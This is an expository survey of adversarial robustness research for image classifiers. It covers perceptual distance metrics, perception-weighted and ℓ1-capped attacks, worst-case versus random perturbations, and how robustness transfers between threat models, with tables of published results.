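The researchers first trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim, then tuned it on NIGHTS to increase M. The next table shows how often LipSim agreed with people, and how often it was guaranteed to agree under any perturbation of the reference up to a given ℓ2 size.

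| Margin used in training | No attack | Proved at 0.14 | Proved at 0.28 | Proved at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

The guarantee lowers agreement with people by 11 to 13 percentage points, and even the largest radius in the table is about a seventh of the ImageNet budget.

The bound prevents LipSim from assigning a large distance to a small pixel change, but it still allows a small distance for an obvious change. For example, a network that gave every image the same output would satisfy the bound, even though the distance between any two images would be zero.

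### Metrics built on robust encoders

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from CLIP and DINO, networks trained for more general purposes. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. The researchers adversarially trained both on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One method, FARE, trains the network to keep its output for a perturbed image close to the original network's output for the clean image. The other, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match perturbed images to the correct class name.

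The resulting distances were tested on NIGHTS by attacking the reference image. DreamSim normally combines three networks, but also comes in single-network versions.

| Metric | No attack | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, CLIP only | 93.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| DreamSim, OpenCLIP only | 95.4% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| DreamSim, DINO only | 94.5% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| DreamSim, all three | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
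| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust DINO (FARE) | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA), tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training raised the CLIP network's accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 92.3%, although such training usually lowers it. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features with little meaning to people. The scores also held up under longer attacks and Square Attack.

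The results on BAPPS are much less encouraging. No tested metric kept more than about 30% under the ℓ∞ attack. Many BAPPS comparisons are close, which makes them easier to reverse. But BAPPS compares distortions of the same image, which are closer to what a perturbation metric has to measure than the changes of pose and content in NIGHTS.

Croce and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, in which a metric assigns a small distance to very different pictures. They built a filter that gives each image the label of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. They then altered sexually explicit images by up to 8/255 to bring them closer to harmless ones. The filter still caught 75.0% of the altered images when it measured similarity with a robust CLIP network trained with FARE, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP and 5.4% for the full DreamSim. In another test, they started from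 a grey image and searched for one that the network would rate as nearly identical to a given photograph. The search produced noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable version of the photograph with robust CLIP.

Some researchers who attack classifiers have not adopted these metrics. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures for its images because the measures disagree and attackers can manipulate them. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS or DISTS value only as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people would miss the change. Reporting nine measures does not define a budget, and requiring an image to stay within a limit on every one would exclude more of the obvious changes but also any subtle change that a single measure overestimates.

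### Repairing a perceptual metric with a norm

These repairs are somewhat circular. Researchers turned to perceptual metrics because ℓp norms match human vision poorly, yet R-LPIPS, LipSim and the robust CLIP metrics all rely on ℓp budgets for their training or guarantees.

A norm can help test a perceptual metric without being a model of perception. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, describe a norm ball with a suitable radius as a stand-in for images that people cannot tell apart, though they agree that pixel norms measure similarity badly. If every change in a small ball is invisible, a perceptual metric should give all of them small distances. This consistency check works even if some invisible changes, such as a one-pixel shift, lie far outside the ball, but it does not cover those changes.

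The reply is convincing only for small radii. People notice some changes even at a radius of 4/255, and the radius of 0.05 used to attack LPIPS is more than three times as large. A good metric should assign more than a negligible distance to a visible change.

Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) address part of this problem in *BiRQA*, which presents a metric that predicts the quality score people would give a distorted image. They note that an attacker's noise slightly changes this score but does not change an object's label. Earlier work therefore corrected the training scores with another metric, which an attacker might also fool. BiRQA instead keeps some images in each training batch unaltered and penalises the network if a perturbed image's predicted score moves past those of unaltered images with slightly better or worse quality.

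On one standard dataset, the rank correlation with human scores under attack rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. The training still limits the noise with an ℓp norm and relies on the assumption that noise within that limit is at most slightly visible, so it depends on the same reply to the circularity objection.

### Searching a set with an irregular shape

Even if a learned distance were reliable, an attack would still have to find the worst permitted image. Norm balls are convex, so any blend of two permitted images is also permitted. Under a learned distance, two images can be within the budget while the blend halfway between them is outside it. The permitted set may curve or have holes, so an attack can get stuck in one part and miss a damaging image in another.

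*Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) measures how much the search method matters. Its attack, PWCF, uses a general-purpose solver that handles almost any distance with a usable gradient. PWCF combines many limits into a single measure of violation, which is zero only when the image meets all of them. It also caps the loss it maximizes, because otherwise the solver would keep increasing the classifier's error without keeping the perturbation within the budget.

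The attacks used an LPIPS budget of 0.5 against an ImageNet-100 network trained to resist LPIPS attacks. Fast-LPA is a faster version of LPA that doesn't move the final image back inside the budget.

| Attack | Fooled the network within the budget | Ended outside the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% |
| PWCF | 100% | 0% |

The same network could look fairly robust or completely vulnerable, depending on the attack. These figures are for a loss that compares the score of the true class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, LPA's success rate fell to 80.5% and PWCF's to 93.6%. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) counts an image as robust under LPIPS only if it withstands both PPGD and LPA. This is a stricter test than PPGD alone, but it could still miss errors that PWCF finds.

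PWCF also reports whether its search has converged, while most attacks stop after a fixed number of steps. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that two of AutoAttack's algorithms often stopped too early at their default settings, even under ordinary norms.

In a later test on 85 images, Liang and colleagues found damaging perturbations with LPIPS sizes far below 0.5 for every image. They conclude that 0.5 is too large a budget, but the result shows only that the network they tested is fragile. Whether a budget is reasonable depends on what people notice, and at 0.5 people noticed LPA's changes about three times as often as PPGD's.

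A stronger search gives a more accurate score under the chosen metric, but it is also more likely to find changes that are obvious to people and that the metric rates as small. Liang and colleagues did not test how visible the changes in PWCF's images were, so its 100% success rate may understate the network's robustness to subtle changes.

Certification does not require a search for adversarial examples. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that stores learned examples, called prototypes, and gives each image the label of the nearest one under LPIPS. Moving an image by a distance r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r. If the nearest correct prototype is 1.0 away and the nearest wrong one is 1.8 away, no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can change the label.

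*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, this classifier labelled 80.3% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 40.5%. An adversarially trained network scored 71.6% without an attack and at most 9.8% under one. The certified figure holds against any attack, but only for perturbations with a small LPIPS distance. The guarantee does not cover a barely visible change that produces a large LPIPS distance, and such a change may well alter the predicted label because the classifier relies on the same distance.

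## Attacks that redistribute a fixed budget

A perceptual metric changes both how much an attacker may alter an image and where. To separate the two effects, researchers can hold the total perturbation fixed, vary where the attacker applies it, and compare attack success on the same classifier and images. Any difference in success then comes from the placement of the perturbation.

Two kinds of weights can guide where the perturbation is placed. Visibility weights favour places where people are less likely to notice a change, such as fur or gravel. Classifier-based weights favour places where a small change has a large effect on the classifier's output. The two can conflict, since a classifier may rely on a smooth patch where people would notice any change.

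An attack can use the weights to set a separate limit for each pixel, which changes the set of permitted perturbations and may change true robust accuracy. It can also use them only to guide its search within the same set. True robust accuracy then stays the same, and a higher success rate means that the unweighted attack missed some of the model's errors.

Perturbations that are the same size in one norm can differ in size in another. Changing a third of an image's values by 12/255 each gives the same ℓ1 size as changing all of them by 4/255, but 1.7 times the ℓ2 size and three times the ℓ∞ size.

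### A map of just noticeable changes

Visibility weights usually come from models of the just noticeable difference (JND) that engineers developed for compressing images and video. A common version combines brightness and texture. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, give this threshold for a background of brightness b, on a scale from 0 to 255:

L = 17 × (1 − √(b/127)) + 3 if b ≤ 127

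L = 3 × (b − 127)/128 + 3 if b > 127

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, add a texture threshold, T. They measure how sharply brightness changes around each pixel in four directions, take the largest result, and multiply it by a blurred map of the image's edges. The two effects overlap, so the combined threshold is a little less than their sum:

JND = T + L − 0.3 × min(T, L)

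(They print the first brightness formula without the final 3. This is probably a misprint, since the threshold at mid-grey would then be zero.)

| Background brightness | Threshold if smooth (T = 0) | Threshold if textured (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark (32) | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Mid-grey (127) | 3.0 | 12.1 |
| Bright (223) | 5.3 | 13.7 |

A uniform budget of 8/255 is well over twice the threshold for smooth mid-grey and less than half the threshold for dark texture.

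### Attack success with visibility weights

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, tested an attack with and without such a map at the same ε. They divide each pixel's threshold by the largest threshold in the image, square the ratio, and multiply the ordinary perturbation by the result. A pixel with the largest threshold keeps its full change of ε, and one with 80% of that threshold keeps 0.64ε. Any change below half of ε is then divided by four, so a pixel with 70% of the largest threshold keeps only about 0.12ε.

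The formula reduces the perturbation in smooth areas without increasing it in textured ones, so the total perturbation size is not matched. The table gives the accuracy of three ordinary networks at ε = 0.2. FashionMNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 12.9% | 9.0% | 43.6% |
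| FGSM with JND weights | 29.5% | 9.2% | 58.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Iterated FGSM with JND weights | 16.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

The weights barely weakened the iterated attack on photographs. But a budget of 0.2 is more than six times 8/255, and undefended networks fail under far smaller changes, so this test was unlikely to reveal any weakening. Zhang and colleagues also found that images from the weighted iterated attack at ε = 0.2 looked similar to images from the unweighted one at 0.01, so the same ε allows very different amounts of visible change in the two attacks.

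Wang and colleagues instead matched the attacks on success and compared how the images looked. They computed perturbations on one ImageNet network, Inception v3, and tested them on six others, three of them adversarially trained. All six classified the 1,000 original images correctly. The uniform attacks had a budget of 14/255. One weighted version set its limits at 2.2 to 2.35 times the JND map, and another applied a similar model to the frequency components of 8-by-8 pixel blocks, the representation used in JPEG files.

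Ten volunteers saw each altered image with its original for two seconds and rated it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). MIM and DIM are iterative versions of FGSM that transfer better between networks.

| Base attack | Uniform budget | Pixel thresholds | Frequency thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8% success, rated 1.79 | 27.8%, rated 2.88 | 29.8%, rated 3.79 |
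| MIM | 38.6%, rated 2.12 | 38.8%, rated 3.17 | 39.5%, rated 3.80 |
| DIM | 49.5%, rated 2.15 | 50.3%, rated 3.15 | 50.5%, rated 3.58 |

The images look much better, but this may be partly because the attack changed them less. This comparison also did not match the total size of the perturbations. In a smooth mid-grey area, 2.2 times the threshold is under 7 steps, less than half the uniform budget of 14.

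In the reverse comparison, Wang and colleagues matched the images on measured quality rather than perturbation size. They lowered the uniform budget until both kinds of image had about the same score on FSIMc, an automatic measure of image similarity. Success rates were then 1.9 to 4.5 points higher with pixel thresholds than with the uniform budget, and 10.1 to 13.1 points higher with frequency thresholds.

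Replacing the uniform budget with frequency thresholds had opposite effects on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which the averages over all six networks hide. With a uniform budget, DIM fooled the three ordinary networks on 67% of images and the three adversarially trained ones on 32%. With frequency thresholds, the rates were 55% and 46%. The adversarially trained networks' advantage shrank from 35 points to 9, so a test with only the uniform attack would greatly overstate their advantage against an attacker who uses frequency thresholds.

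### Frequency, colour and sound

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also sets a JND limit for each frequency band, but for a single pattern added to every image. The paper reports a fooling rate about 10% higher than an earlier universal attack when the two are matched on visibility rather than total size. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

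*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) varied the frequencies of the perturbations while keeping the budget fixed. It used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to attack AI systems that process both images and text. Low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples and high-frequency attacks on 82.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The systems were vulnerable in both bands, so a metric that restricts only one would still allow many successful attacks. The ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so the perturbations could still differ in ℓ1 or ℓ2 size.

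Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP) fits the noise to each image's spectrum instead of using a fixed frequency band. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published the method in December 2025, and Doshisha University announced it. Faint and strong noise can have the same spectral shape, so a comparison at a fixed budget would need a separate limit on the noise's total size.

People are also more sensitive to some colours than others. Liu and colleagues weight changes to green at 0.587, red at 0.299 and blue at 0.114. They describe an earlier attack, by Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues, that minimises perceptual colour distance instead of an ordinary norm of the RGB values. That attack aims to make large changes that people don't notice, so it deliberately doesn't match the total RGB change of other attacks. GreedyFool, Liu and colleagues' own attack, combines brightness, texture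 and colour in one measure of visibility. It succeeds on every image, but it doesn't limit that measure, so the result isn't for a fixed budget.

Attacks on speech recognition can use auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one of similar pitch inaudible. The attacker estimates the masking threshold at each moment and frequency and keeps the added noise below it. If this threshold is the only limit, the total noise allowed varies between recordings, because a loud recording can hide more noise than a quiet one.

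### Spending the budget where the classifier is sensitive

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) keeps the set of permitted perturbations fixed and changes only how the attack selects from it. The attack may change an image's values by at most 4/255 on average and any single value by at most about 12/255. The second limit stops the attack from concentrating the change in a few pixels.

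Before the attack, they measure how strongly the network's score for the correct class responds to a small change at each pixel. They scale this map, M, to an average of 1. The attack then maximises

classification loss + λ × Σ (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| / (total ℓ1 budget)

The second term rewards changes where the network is more sensitive than average and penalises them elsewhere. It is zero when λ = 0. The table shows attack success on images that each network had classified correctly, and the share of the perturbation that fell on the most sensitive tenth of the image.

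| λ | CIFAR-10 success | Share on top tenth | ImageNet success | Share on top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 29.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| 1.0 | 14.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% | 25.7% |

Both networks are adversarially trained. The CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues, tested on 1,000 images, and the ImageNet network is a Swin-L transformer, tested on 500. At the best settings, the attack success rate roughly doubles on CIFAR-10 and rises by 19 percentage points on ImageNet, but these settings are known only after testing. Shirian and Vadaei had used other images to choose values beforehand, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet, which gave success rates of 19.6% and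 36.8%.

An uneven perturbation can help this search even when it doesn't favour the most sensitive pixels, though it doesn't always. Randomly shuffled maps raised the success rate to 14.2% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on ImageNet, increases about two-fifths as large as those from the real maps. A reversed map, which favours the least sensitive pixels, raised the rate to 14.5% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it gave 23.4%, slightly less than using no map.

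The stronger attack also distorts images more, by two perceptual measures. In the main test, on ten robust networks, the weighted attack beat the best of three other attacks by 2.5 to 17.7 points without using a larger ℓ1 total. But on the ImageNet networks its mean LPIPS distance was 0.051, against about 0.042 for each of the others, and its mean DISTS distance was 0.103, against 0.082 to 0.084. Both distances were also higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they remained higher when Shirian and Vadaei compared only images on which both attacks had succeeded. They did not report these distances for each value of λ, so readers cannot tell from the sweep how much measured distortion comes with each extra point of success.

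The three competing attacks were also fairly weak for this threat model. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 attack, APGD-ℓ1, did much better once Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to the same limits. The next table converts the attack success rates for a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues into robust accuracy.

| Attack within the same limits | Success on correctly classified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
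| Best of the three rivals | 10.3% | 84% |
| With sensitivity weights | 18.0% | 77% |
| Adapted APGD-ℓ1 | 32.6% | 63% |

The permitted set is the same in every row, so 63% is the best estimate. The weights only partly compensated for a weak search, but a researcher who saw only the first two rows might conclude that they had revealed a new weakness.

### Capping the change to each value

An ordinary ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an input but sets no separate cap on the change to each value, and attacks often make large changes to a few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much the attacks' success depends on these large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and repeated each attack with the change to any value capped at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255.

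They then report the tightest cap at which the attack keeps at least 95% of its uncapped success. For example, APGD-ℓ1 without a cap fooled an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 on 89.0% of correctly classified images, so a capped attack had to reach 84.6%. It reached 85.0% at 4/255 and fell short at 2/255, so the reported cap is 4/255. For ordinary networks, all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset kept at least 95% of their uncapped success at a cap of 32/255 or tighter.

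The rule can select too small a cap when the uncapped attack is weak. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. The rule selects 4/255 because its measured retention is 106%. But every capped perturbation is also allowed without a cap, so the best uncapped attack would succeed on at least 78.8% of images. The success rate measured at 4/255 is at most 85% of that attack's success rate.

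Robust networks gave much less uniform results. Shirian and colleagues used ℓ1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE is another ℓ1 attack.

| Network | Trained for | Selected cap, APGD-ℓ1 | Selected cap, SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| XCiT-S12, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | None met the rule | 64/255 |
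| XCiT-S12, ImageNet | ℓ∞ | None met the rule | 4/255 |

Under APGD-ℓ1, the cap matters most for the two networks trained only for ℓ∞. This makes sense because ℓ∞ training makes a network resist small changes to every value, and a tight cap limits the attacker to small changes. If a real attacker can't make large local changes, an uncapped ℓ1 test may understate such a network's robustness.

SLIDE kept its full success rate on ImageNet under a cap of 4/255, but it fooled that network on only 6.0% of 731 images, compared with 20.8% for APGD-ℓ1. This apparent counterexample is therefore weak evidence about what a strong attacker needs.

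The choice to require 95% retention also matters more for robust networks. Their median selected cap is 32/255 at 90% retention and 64/255 at 95%, and at 99% the rule selects no cap for most of them. For ordinary networks, the median is 8/255 at both 90% and 95%, and 32/255 at 99%.

Shirian and colleagues measured perceptual distances only on the ordinary ResNet-50. They compared capped and uncapped versions of the same image, using only images on which both versions of the attack succeeded. The FMN-ℓ1 attack looks for the smallest damaging perturbation.

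| Attack and selected cap | Change in success | Median change in LPIPS | Median change in DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-ℓ1, 4/255 | −3.9 points | −0.0105 | −0.0110 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | −2.9 points | −0.0019 | −0.0022 |
| FMN-ℓ1, 8/255 | −1.4 points | −0.0012 | −0.0014 |

For scale, the median LPIPS distance of the uncapped APGD-ℓ1 images was 0.0155. The capped and uncapped attacks had the same ℓ1 budget but did not have to use all of it. In a separate test with APGD-ℓ1 and SLIDE, Shirian and colleagues matched the ℓ1 size of each pair of perturbations almost exactly. The capped perturbations still had much lower peaks and spread over more values, so the cap had changed how the perturbation was distributed, not just its total size.

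At a fixed ℓ1 size, then, perturbations caused less measured distortion when they were spread out than when they were concentrated. Neither experiment tested what people noticed. Fixing the ℓ1 norm also makes this result more likely, because spreading the same ℓ1 total over more values lowers the perturbation's ℓ2 size.

Clipping a perturbation to the cap after the attack has finished makes the attack much less successful than enforcing the cap at every step. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, clipping completed APGD-ℓ1 perturbations gave a success rate of 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the attack respected the cap throughout. For FMN-ℓ1, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack redistribute it. The Projected Displacement tests by Muthukumar and colleagues have the same weakness.

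### Worst-case and random directions of equal size

Some engineers use adversarial attacks to judge safety when there is no attacker, for example when a camera adds random noise. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tested whether an attack's success is evidence of how random perturbations of the same size affect a model.

The test starts with the direction of a successful attack, v, scaled to length 1. It adds κv to random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, rescales the sum to the size of the original attack, and checks whether the classifier makes an error. The direction is completely random at κ = 0 and approaches v as κ grows. The risk around v is the share of noise draws that cause an error.

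Rossolini uses the fourth root of the number of input values as a reference κ, which is about 20 for ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions. Under ℓ2, a perturbation with this κ is still very close to random. It makes an angle of about 87 degrees with the attack, where 90 degrees would mean no relation.

The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, four ordinary networks and 256 random draws for each image. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The last attack, DN, is Rossolini's own and searches for damaging directions surrounded by many others.

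| Attack | Attack success | Errors among noisy draws at κ ≈ 20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% |

PGD succeeds on every image, but noise biased slightly toward its perturbations almost never causes an error. FGSM succeeds on fewer images, but its directions lie in wider regions of error, so a stronger attack is not a better guide to failures under random noise.

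Even these percentages don't measure the risk from pure noise, because the draws are still biased towards a known weakness. In another test, Rossolini tried up to 700,000 purely random perturbations on each image and counted the image as an error if any fooled the network. This still found far fewer errors than the attacks did, except at large budgets.

An attack success rate of 100% can greatly overstate the danger from random noise. Assuming that a network which resists random noise will also resist attacks is a worse mistake for security, because a network that survives hundreds of thousands of random perturbations may still fail under one that an attacker computes in 20 steps.

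## Training on one metric and testing on another

Adversarial training uses only perturbations within the permitted set, so it may increase, decrease, or not change a network's robustness to other perturbations. Testing with the training metric and budget can't show which effect it had.

### Transfer between five kinds of attack

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one kind of attack, and tested every network against all five kinds. These were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, a JPEG attack that changed the image's frequency components, and an elastic attack that warped the image smoothly. They used six or seven perturbation budgets for each kind, for a total of 32 attacks.

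Each attack had to produce a specific wrong class, picked at random from the 99 available. This is harder than causing just any error, so the networks look more accurate here than they would in an ordinary benchmark.

Robustness to elastic attacks transferred poorly to other attacks. Training at large elastic budgets generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other kind. True accuracy against elastic attacks may be lower than measured, because Kang and colleagues weren't confident that their search found the most damaging warps.

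Robustness transferred better between norms. ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against the other four kinds. This held at every budget where ℓ∞ training was useful, so the result doesn't depend on how one matches an ℓ2 budget to an ℓ∞ budget.

Other conclusions did depend on the budgets. When the researchers deliberately used ranges of unequal strength, ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. A transfer experiment that uses only one ε for each attack can therefore show little more than which ε was larger.

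### ImageNet-UA

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the same team (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) then introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks that a developer has not trained against. Its six attacks are ℓ1, elastic, JPEG and three new ones, which add fog, snow or striped patterns known as Gabor noise. The attacker adjusts the fog's shape, the snow's direction and intensity, or the stripes' angle and width to mislead the network. Developers may train against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, but the team advises against training on these six.

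Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network with specialists. For each attack, it uses six budgets and computes

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack)

A network scores 100 if it matches the specialists' accuracy and 50 if it reaches half of it. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

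| Training | Accuracy, no attack | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

The network trained at ℓ∞ 16/255 scores 89.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 37.5 against unforeseen ones. Increasing the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost 5. Someone comparing only ℓ∞ scores would also choose this network over the ℓ2-trained one, even though the ℓ2-trained network scores 13 points higher against unforeseen attacks and is more accurate on unaltered images.

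The table is also good evidence that norm training transfers. Training at ℓ∞ 1/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by half a point and more than doubled the unforeseen score. The best ℓ2 training, which used none of the six attacks, raised the unforeseen score from 14.0 to 50.7, about half of what the specialists achieved.

One of the benchmark's six attacks is an ℓ1 attack, so the gap doesn't only reflect attacks that are far from the norms used in training. The budgets also go up to the point where even a specialist's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people, so some of the failures behind the gap may involve changes that are obvious or that alter the true label.

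*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* presents a later version of the benchmark with eighteen new attacks and identifies a range of training strategies that improve robustness to them.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Another approach is to train against a set of perturbations broad enough to cover many kinds of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with perceptual adversarial training (PAT). At each step, an attack changes the training images within a maximum LPIPS distance of the originals, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly.

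Running the full LPA attack at every step would take too long, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, which skips the search for the best penalty weight. Some training images exceed the budget, which is acceptable in training but would invalidate a test. One version of PAT measures LPIPS with a fixed AlexNet. The other uses the features of the network being trained, so the set of permitted perturbations changes as the network learns.

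The researchers tested PAT-trained networks on attacks not used in training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring on both datasets, and JPEG on ImageNet-100 only. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of these attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, union of four | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
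| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Worst of the four test attacks | 84.0% | 21.4% | – | – |
| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) using the network's own features matched the robustness of a network trained on the test attacks, in a quarter of the training time. The version using AlexNet features was 6 points more accurate under attack, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 23 points lower than with normal training. On ImageNet-100, this accuracy fell by 16.5 points with the network's own features and 13.4 with AlexNet features. Training against ℓ2 attacks lowered it by 13.8 points, so most of the loss comes with any strong adversarial training.

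Nearly all of PAT's advantage over ℓ2 training on ImageNet-100 comes from two attacks. PAT using the network's own features raised accuracy from 22.8% to 51.3% under warping and from 31.2% to 45.1% under recolouring, while accuracy under the other three attacks fell by 1 to 4 points. An ℓ∞ leaderboard would not show this advantage. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the two PAT networks scored 30.2% and 28.7%, against 49.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

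Laidlaw and colleagues also report a gain of around 15 points in average accuracy against unseen attacks on ImageNet-100. This figure is too high, apparently because their average for a network trained on one of the five attacks leaves out that attack's score but still divides by five. On the four attacks that neither network had trained against, the ℓ2-trained network averaged 39.2% and PAT 48.6%, a gain of 9 points.

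The earlier tests with LPA and a general-purpose solver showed that PAT has little robustness to stronger attacks under its own metric. Its union scores could fall too, because Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the two norms but only one algorithm each for warping, recolouring and JPEG. A better search might find more errors.

### Small norm budgets and ordinary image damage

The best evidence that norm training transfers comes from tests on common corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects. These usually change an image by far more than adversarial training budgets allow, so any benefit must extend well beyond the perturbations used in training. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks at a range of budgets and tested them on 15 corruptions at five levels of severity.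 The table shows the results at the best budget for each norm.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training raised accuracy by almost 9 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 1.5 points on unaltered ones. The gain depended on a small perturbation budget. The best ℓ∞ result came from training at about 1/255, while training at the benchmark budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. A developer who picks the network with the highest score at 8/255 could therefore lose the whole gain on corrupted images.

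Many earlier papers found that adversarial training didn't help with corruptions. According to Kireev and colleagues, those papers used publicly available robust networks without adjusting the training budget, which may explain the finding.

The gain from this transfer was less than a point on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose on average for noise, blur, weather and digital effects, but fell for fog and low contrast. The drop for fog is consistent with the RobustBench example.

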